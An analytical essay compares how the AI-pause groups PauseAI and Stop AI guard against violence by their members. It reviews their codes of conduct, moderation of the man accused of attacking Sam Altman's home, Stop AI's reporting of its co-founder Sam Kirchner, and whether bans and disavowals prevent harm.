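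Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization", and lawbreaking is central to its method. Its members have consulted Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), a catalog of tactics that includes sit-ins, obstruction and seeking jail. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, which announced the group's October 2024 blockade, an organizer wrote that the group refuses to work with any activist whose plans aren't peaceful.

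| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Forbidden, including verbal aggression | Forbidden |
| Property damage | Forbidden, and counted as violence | Blockades have used chains and padlocks |
| Lawbreaking | Forbidden at protests | A main tactic, with arrest expected |
| Targeting individuals or homes | Threats and sharing private information as a threat forbidden in its own spaces | Protests at company offices; has confronted Altman at a public event |
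| Reporting threats to police | Protesters must tell organizers or police immediately | Reported its own co-founder in November 2025 |

The rules are least complete on individuals and their homes. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which covers its events and online spaces, forbids threatening people by sharing their private information. A member who posted Altman's address on PauseAI's server as a threat would clearly break this rule, but it is less clear what would happen to a member who posted it on X. Neither of PauseAI's codes mentions protests outside private homes, so a quiet, legal vigil at an executive's house would apparently be allowed unless organizers considered it intimidation. Given how campaigns against animal researchers developed, a rule against going to people's homes seems worth adding. PauseAI would lose very little, since it could protest at the companies' offices instead.

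Stop AI has set different limits. In November 2025 a member of its legal team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in San Francisco. This targeted an individual, but it happened in public and nobody approached his family. The group's language has sometimes been much worse. Techdirt reports that its X account called Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer". PauseAI's code forbids name-calling and Extinction Rebellion's forbids verbal violence, so that post would probably have broken either group's rules.

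Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has argued at length against violence. His essays give people reasons to stay peaceful, but they don't include guidance for moderators on how to respond to a worrying message.

### What has changed since April 2026

PauseAI's codes are undated and don't mention the firebombing, so there is little reason to treat them as a response to it. The group's *Safeguarding Protocol*, which tells organizers how to handle reports of harm, looks unfinished because it still lists the outside adviser who would hear complaints about senior leaders as "to be confirmed". PauseAI promises to review the procedure every year and after any significant incident.

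Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told Duffy that the group would respond to the attack with a decision to "double down" on peaceful, lawful advocacy. He evidently thought the group's rules were right and that it needed to keep following them.

Stop AI made its biggest changes before April 2026. It says it removed both founders in 2025 after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". One of them, Guido Reichstadter, had written his remark about bullets and AGI developers in September 2024. If that remark was a reason for removing him, the group took at least three months to act. It may have taken more than a year, because a press release for November 21, 2025 still listed him among the "Stop AI defendants", though that phrase may refer only to the court case. By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders, who said they were committed to nonviolence in both speech and action.

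### The accused man on two servers

Daniel Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years before the attack. Under PauseAI's *Values*, anyone can join the server and attend meetings, because the group depends on volunteers and wants to make it easy for newcomers to help. He posted 34 messages there, about one every three weeks. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) says he "regularly posted" there, which is accurate in a sense but suggests he was much more active.

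eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes messages in which he called the development of AI "a race to the grave" and predicted the end of human intellectual dominance. On December 3, 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That looks like a warning now. On PauseAI's server it would have been unremarkable, because the group's own statement of values says "We need to act" and warns against the comfort of just talking. A volunteer could have posted his sentence the night before handing out leaflets.

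Moderators flagged one of his messages as ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI didn't quote the message in its statement or say when he posted it, so outsiders can't judge whether a warning was enough. He kept his account, and Duffy reports that he was still posting in the weeks before the attack.

PauseAI banned him after news of the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them. Deleting them all would have destroyed the best evidence for PauseAI's claim that he never explicitly called for violence, so the group should save a copy before it deletes anything. Discord itself banned him for "off-platform behavior", Lozano and Oyekanmi report, but announced the ban three days after his arrest.

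His contact with Stop AI was much shorter. Several months before the attack he joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says it gave him a firm yes and he stopped posting. The Straits Times reported a more alarming account from Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore, who said he asked whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. The group's own post, which Goldman quotes, doesn't mention founders. Someone might ask the general question to argue about Andreas Malm's book, but there are few innocent reasons to ask about violence against founders.

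Even the milder question deserved a follow-up. A moderator could have asked him privately why he wanted to know. He might have lied or left anyway, but the flat "yes" ended one of the few known conversations in which he raised violence with people who firmly opposed it.

Several other people had seen warning signs. Duffy reports that he made his remark about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, *The Last Invention*. His parents knew about his mental health problems. PauseAI's moderators had the ambiguous message, and Stop AI's had the question about violence. These signs were weak evidence individually, but together they would have justified at least a call to his family. There is no indication that anyone knew about all of them.

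PauseAI and Stop AI could share the names of people who worry them. PauseAI US says it hasn't worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding, so the groups would have to negotiate this. Volunteers would also be keeping a list of people, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Campaigners who object to Anthropic's "person-of-interest process" would find such a list hard to defend, unless it was limited to people who had talked about committing violence themselves.

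### Stop AI reports its co-founder

Sam Kirchner, 27, had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends believed him. They also thought he was hotheaded and under great strain. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister.

On Sunday, November 16, 2025, Kirchner argued with other organizers about the wording of messages for a demonstration and walked out of the meeting. This account comes from Wynd Kaufmyn and Matthew Hall, whom the group had elected leader less than three weeks earlier. That evening Kirchner allegedly demanded access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. The next day Kirchner was apologetic but told Hall that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Reporters could not reach Kirchner, so his side is missing.

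Accounts of a possible weapon also differ. Stop AI said in the statement that Techdirt reproduces that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. City Journal writes that Kirchner wanted to buy one with the group's money, which would be a much more definite plan.

Members called the San Francisco police that Monday, but nothing came of it. They then mostly dealt with the problem themselves, keeping Kirchner away from the money, expelling him and staying in contact with him until Thursday evening. He had agreed to admit publicly what he had done, and the group didn't think he was an immediate threat.

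Before dawn on Friday, November 21, he posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing about an earlier blockade. Members went to his apartment and found it unlocked, with his laptop and phone still inside. They called the police again and warned the security teams at the major AI companies.

Late that morning the police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. City Journal cautions that this man may not have been Kirchner. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and sent them three photographs of the suspect. The company also told them to take off their badges when they left and avoid wearing its logo. Later, a senior member of OpenAI's security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

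Stop AI publicly named Kirchner the next day and said it didn't know of any specific threat. That statement is hard to reconcile with calls to police saying he had threatened to murder people at several OpenAI offices.

A judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he missed the hearing, and in early December police warned that he could be armed and dangerous. His bicycle was missing, so friends suspected he had gone camping. In July 2026 nobody knew where he was, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report. No attack followed, but it is impossible to tell whether the warnings prevented one or he never intended one.

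Stop AI still did better here than anyone did in April. Its members called the police the day after the alleged assault, which no outsider reading Kirchner's posts could have done. They called even though several of them, including Kaufmyn, were being prosecuted for blocking OpenAI's doors and had reason to avoid the police.

The weak point was the four days between the two calls. In California, the police can ask a judge for an order that temporarily bars a dangerous person from having or buying guns. A punch and one remark about nonviolence might not have been enough evidence for an order, but the request would at least have led somebody to look into the case. Stop AI could also have warned the companies on Monday, but that would have risked ruining the reputation of a man who had just apologized, and his friends may have hoped they could still change his mind.

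### Who the precautions reach

Screening applies to people who want a role in a group. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. She said the accused man never got past the public server, which is separate from the channels her organization uses to plan protests. So the strictest rules applied to people organizers had already met, while a stranger could join the server without signing anything.

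People whom a group screens out can also organize somewhere else. Kirchner and Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Removing them protected PauseAI, which could truthfully say in November 2025 that it had nothing to do with Kirchner. But the two men then founded Stop AI and were its central organizers for about a year, with no leaders above them. PauseAI could hardly have kept people who refused to follow its rules, but expelling them did not reduce any risk they posed.

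When a man who has posted on a group's open server is accused of a crime, the group can ban him from the server but can't expel him, because he was never a member. PauseAI could require people to talk to an organizer before they join discussions, and leave only its announcements open to everyone. Organizers would then know more about the people on the server, and would have had at least one chance to question someone like Moreno-Gama. But the group would grow more slowly, which is a serious drawback for a movement that hopes to win a treaty through public pressure.

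Protest training reaches even fewer people. Participants typically rehearse what to do if a police officer or an angry bystander grabs them, so that they don't hit back by reflex. This helps groups that block doors, because a scuffle could easily injure someone. It has no effect on people who don't attend, and PauseAI says the accused man attended none of its events.

Experience of peaceful protest doesn't guarantee that someone will stay peaceful, either. Kirchner had repeatedly taken part in blockades and risked arrest. According to Hall, he was exasperated by how slowly the movement was going. Sizemore argues that nonviolent organizing matters even more after the April attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That is probably true for most of them, including Kaufmyn, but more than a year of peaceful action that hadn't stopped OpenAI may have made Kirchner less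 committed to nonviolence.

Some of the language that critics complain about comes from accounts that no campaign group controls, and PauseAI's moderators can't ban anyone from X. According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Johnston linked one such X account, which was posing as a doomer, to an industry-backed organization.

### Banning someone or talking to him

Banning a member who talks of violence protects the other members. According to prosecutors, Moreno-Gama wrote a document in which he asked others to join him in killing AI executives, and a server full of frightened young people would be a good place to look for accomplices. Tolerating talk of violence could also make other members think the group secretly approves of it.

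But a ban also separates the person from people who might dissuade him. PauseAI defended its own existence on similar grounds in its statement after the attack, saying that without organized peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. If that is right, banning a desperate member risks leaving him in that position. He may also move to a forum where people encourage him.

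Letting someone stay on a group's server helps prevent violence only if somebody there talks to him. PauseAI warned the accused man and let him stay. Stop AI told him that talk of violence would get him banned, and he left. He allegedly went on to attack Altman's home. Nothing in either group's account suggests that anyone talked with him at greater length about violence.

PauseAI already has most of what it would need to do this. Its code allows responses ranging from an informal conversation to a permanent ban and a report to the authorities. Under its safeguarding protocol, moderators must pass concerns to a designated person, who decides whether to contact the police and keeps a written record. The protocol lists warning signs, including distress and sudden changes in behavior. It also explains how to respond to someone who reports abuse, by asking open questions, getting contact details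 and following up within a week.

The protocol is mostly about protecting participants, especially minors, from harassment and abuse, with much less about participants who might hurt somebody outside the group. But the listening procedure would suit a conversation with a 20-year-old who asks whether he may talk about violence. Volunteers shouldn't handle such conversations alone, because they may be frightened and aren't trained to assess whether someone is dangerous.

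Groups could also adopt a simple rule that treats vague and specific remarks differently. If someone wrote that peaceful protest is pointless, the group would talk to him privately. If he mentioned a named target, a weapon or a plan, the group would report him to the police immediately, save his messages and then ban him. Based on what PauseAI has disclosed, the accused man would have got a private conversation, which might have changed nothing, particularly if his lawyer is right that he was in a mental health crisis.

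### Whether disavowal is enough

The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's home on the day it happened, and Mowshowitz told his readers not to tolerate anyone who uses violence. Such statements deny an attacker the approval of people he may admire, and they make it harder for reporters to present him as representing the movement. They probably do little to stop someone who has already decided to attack. Moreno-Gama had been a member of the server of a group that openly rejects violence for two years, and Stop AI had told him that even talking about violence would get him banned.

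Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued since 2024 that the groups' rules against violence aren't enough. That year she said it was necessary that PauseAI and Stop AI didn't allow "even joking about violence", but asked for stronger condemnation. After the April attack she told Goldman that there had been warning signs all along, including the lockdown at OpenAI. She also pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign that reads, "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI."

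Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence but objects to "raising the stakes about doom". The sign has no blood on it and threatens nobody, so it would presumably pass PauseAI US's check. A code of conduct would have to ban extinction warnings to satisfy her objection, and a pause movement that stopped giving them would lose its main reason to exist.

Campaigners reply that critics apply a double standard. *You can't trust violence* says that some people taunt campaigners for not bombing AI companies, while others blame them when somebody turns violent. Mauro Lubrano also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. He recommends engaging with them and warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

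The reply is convincing about guilt, but Weiss-Blatt could fairly ask what the groups learned from Kirchner's case before April. Stop AI seems to have learned something, as Hall said it would offer a more hopeful message "rather than just trying to scare people", and one of his ideas was a global general strike. PauseAI responded, correctly, that Stop AI was a separate organization. That protected PauseAI's reputation, but it also had an open server where other frightened people were posting.

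Some people tried to distance themselves by removing old material. The podcast host John Sherman publicly begged Kirchner not to hurt anyone, then took down the interview in which Kirchner dismissed the importance of a criminal record. He also removed the documentary, which had about 60,000 views. The deletions keep new listeners from coming across those remarks by accident, but they also make it harder to study what Kirchner said before he disappeared, although Weiss-Blatt kept copies.

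A public disavowal may also have to reach the person it condemns. In its statement on Kirchner, Stop AI disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms", then told him directly that the group cared about him and that he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that, whatever that line meant, his work on AI had to be over. The commenter also thought it inappropriate to end with a promise that the group would win, on a day when hundreds of OpenAI employees were afraid of him. The slogan helped nobody, but if Kirchner was armed and reading the statement, the assurance that he could still turn back was probably the part most likely to protect those employees.
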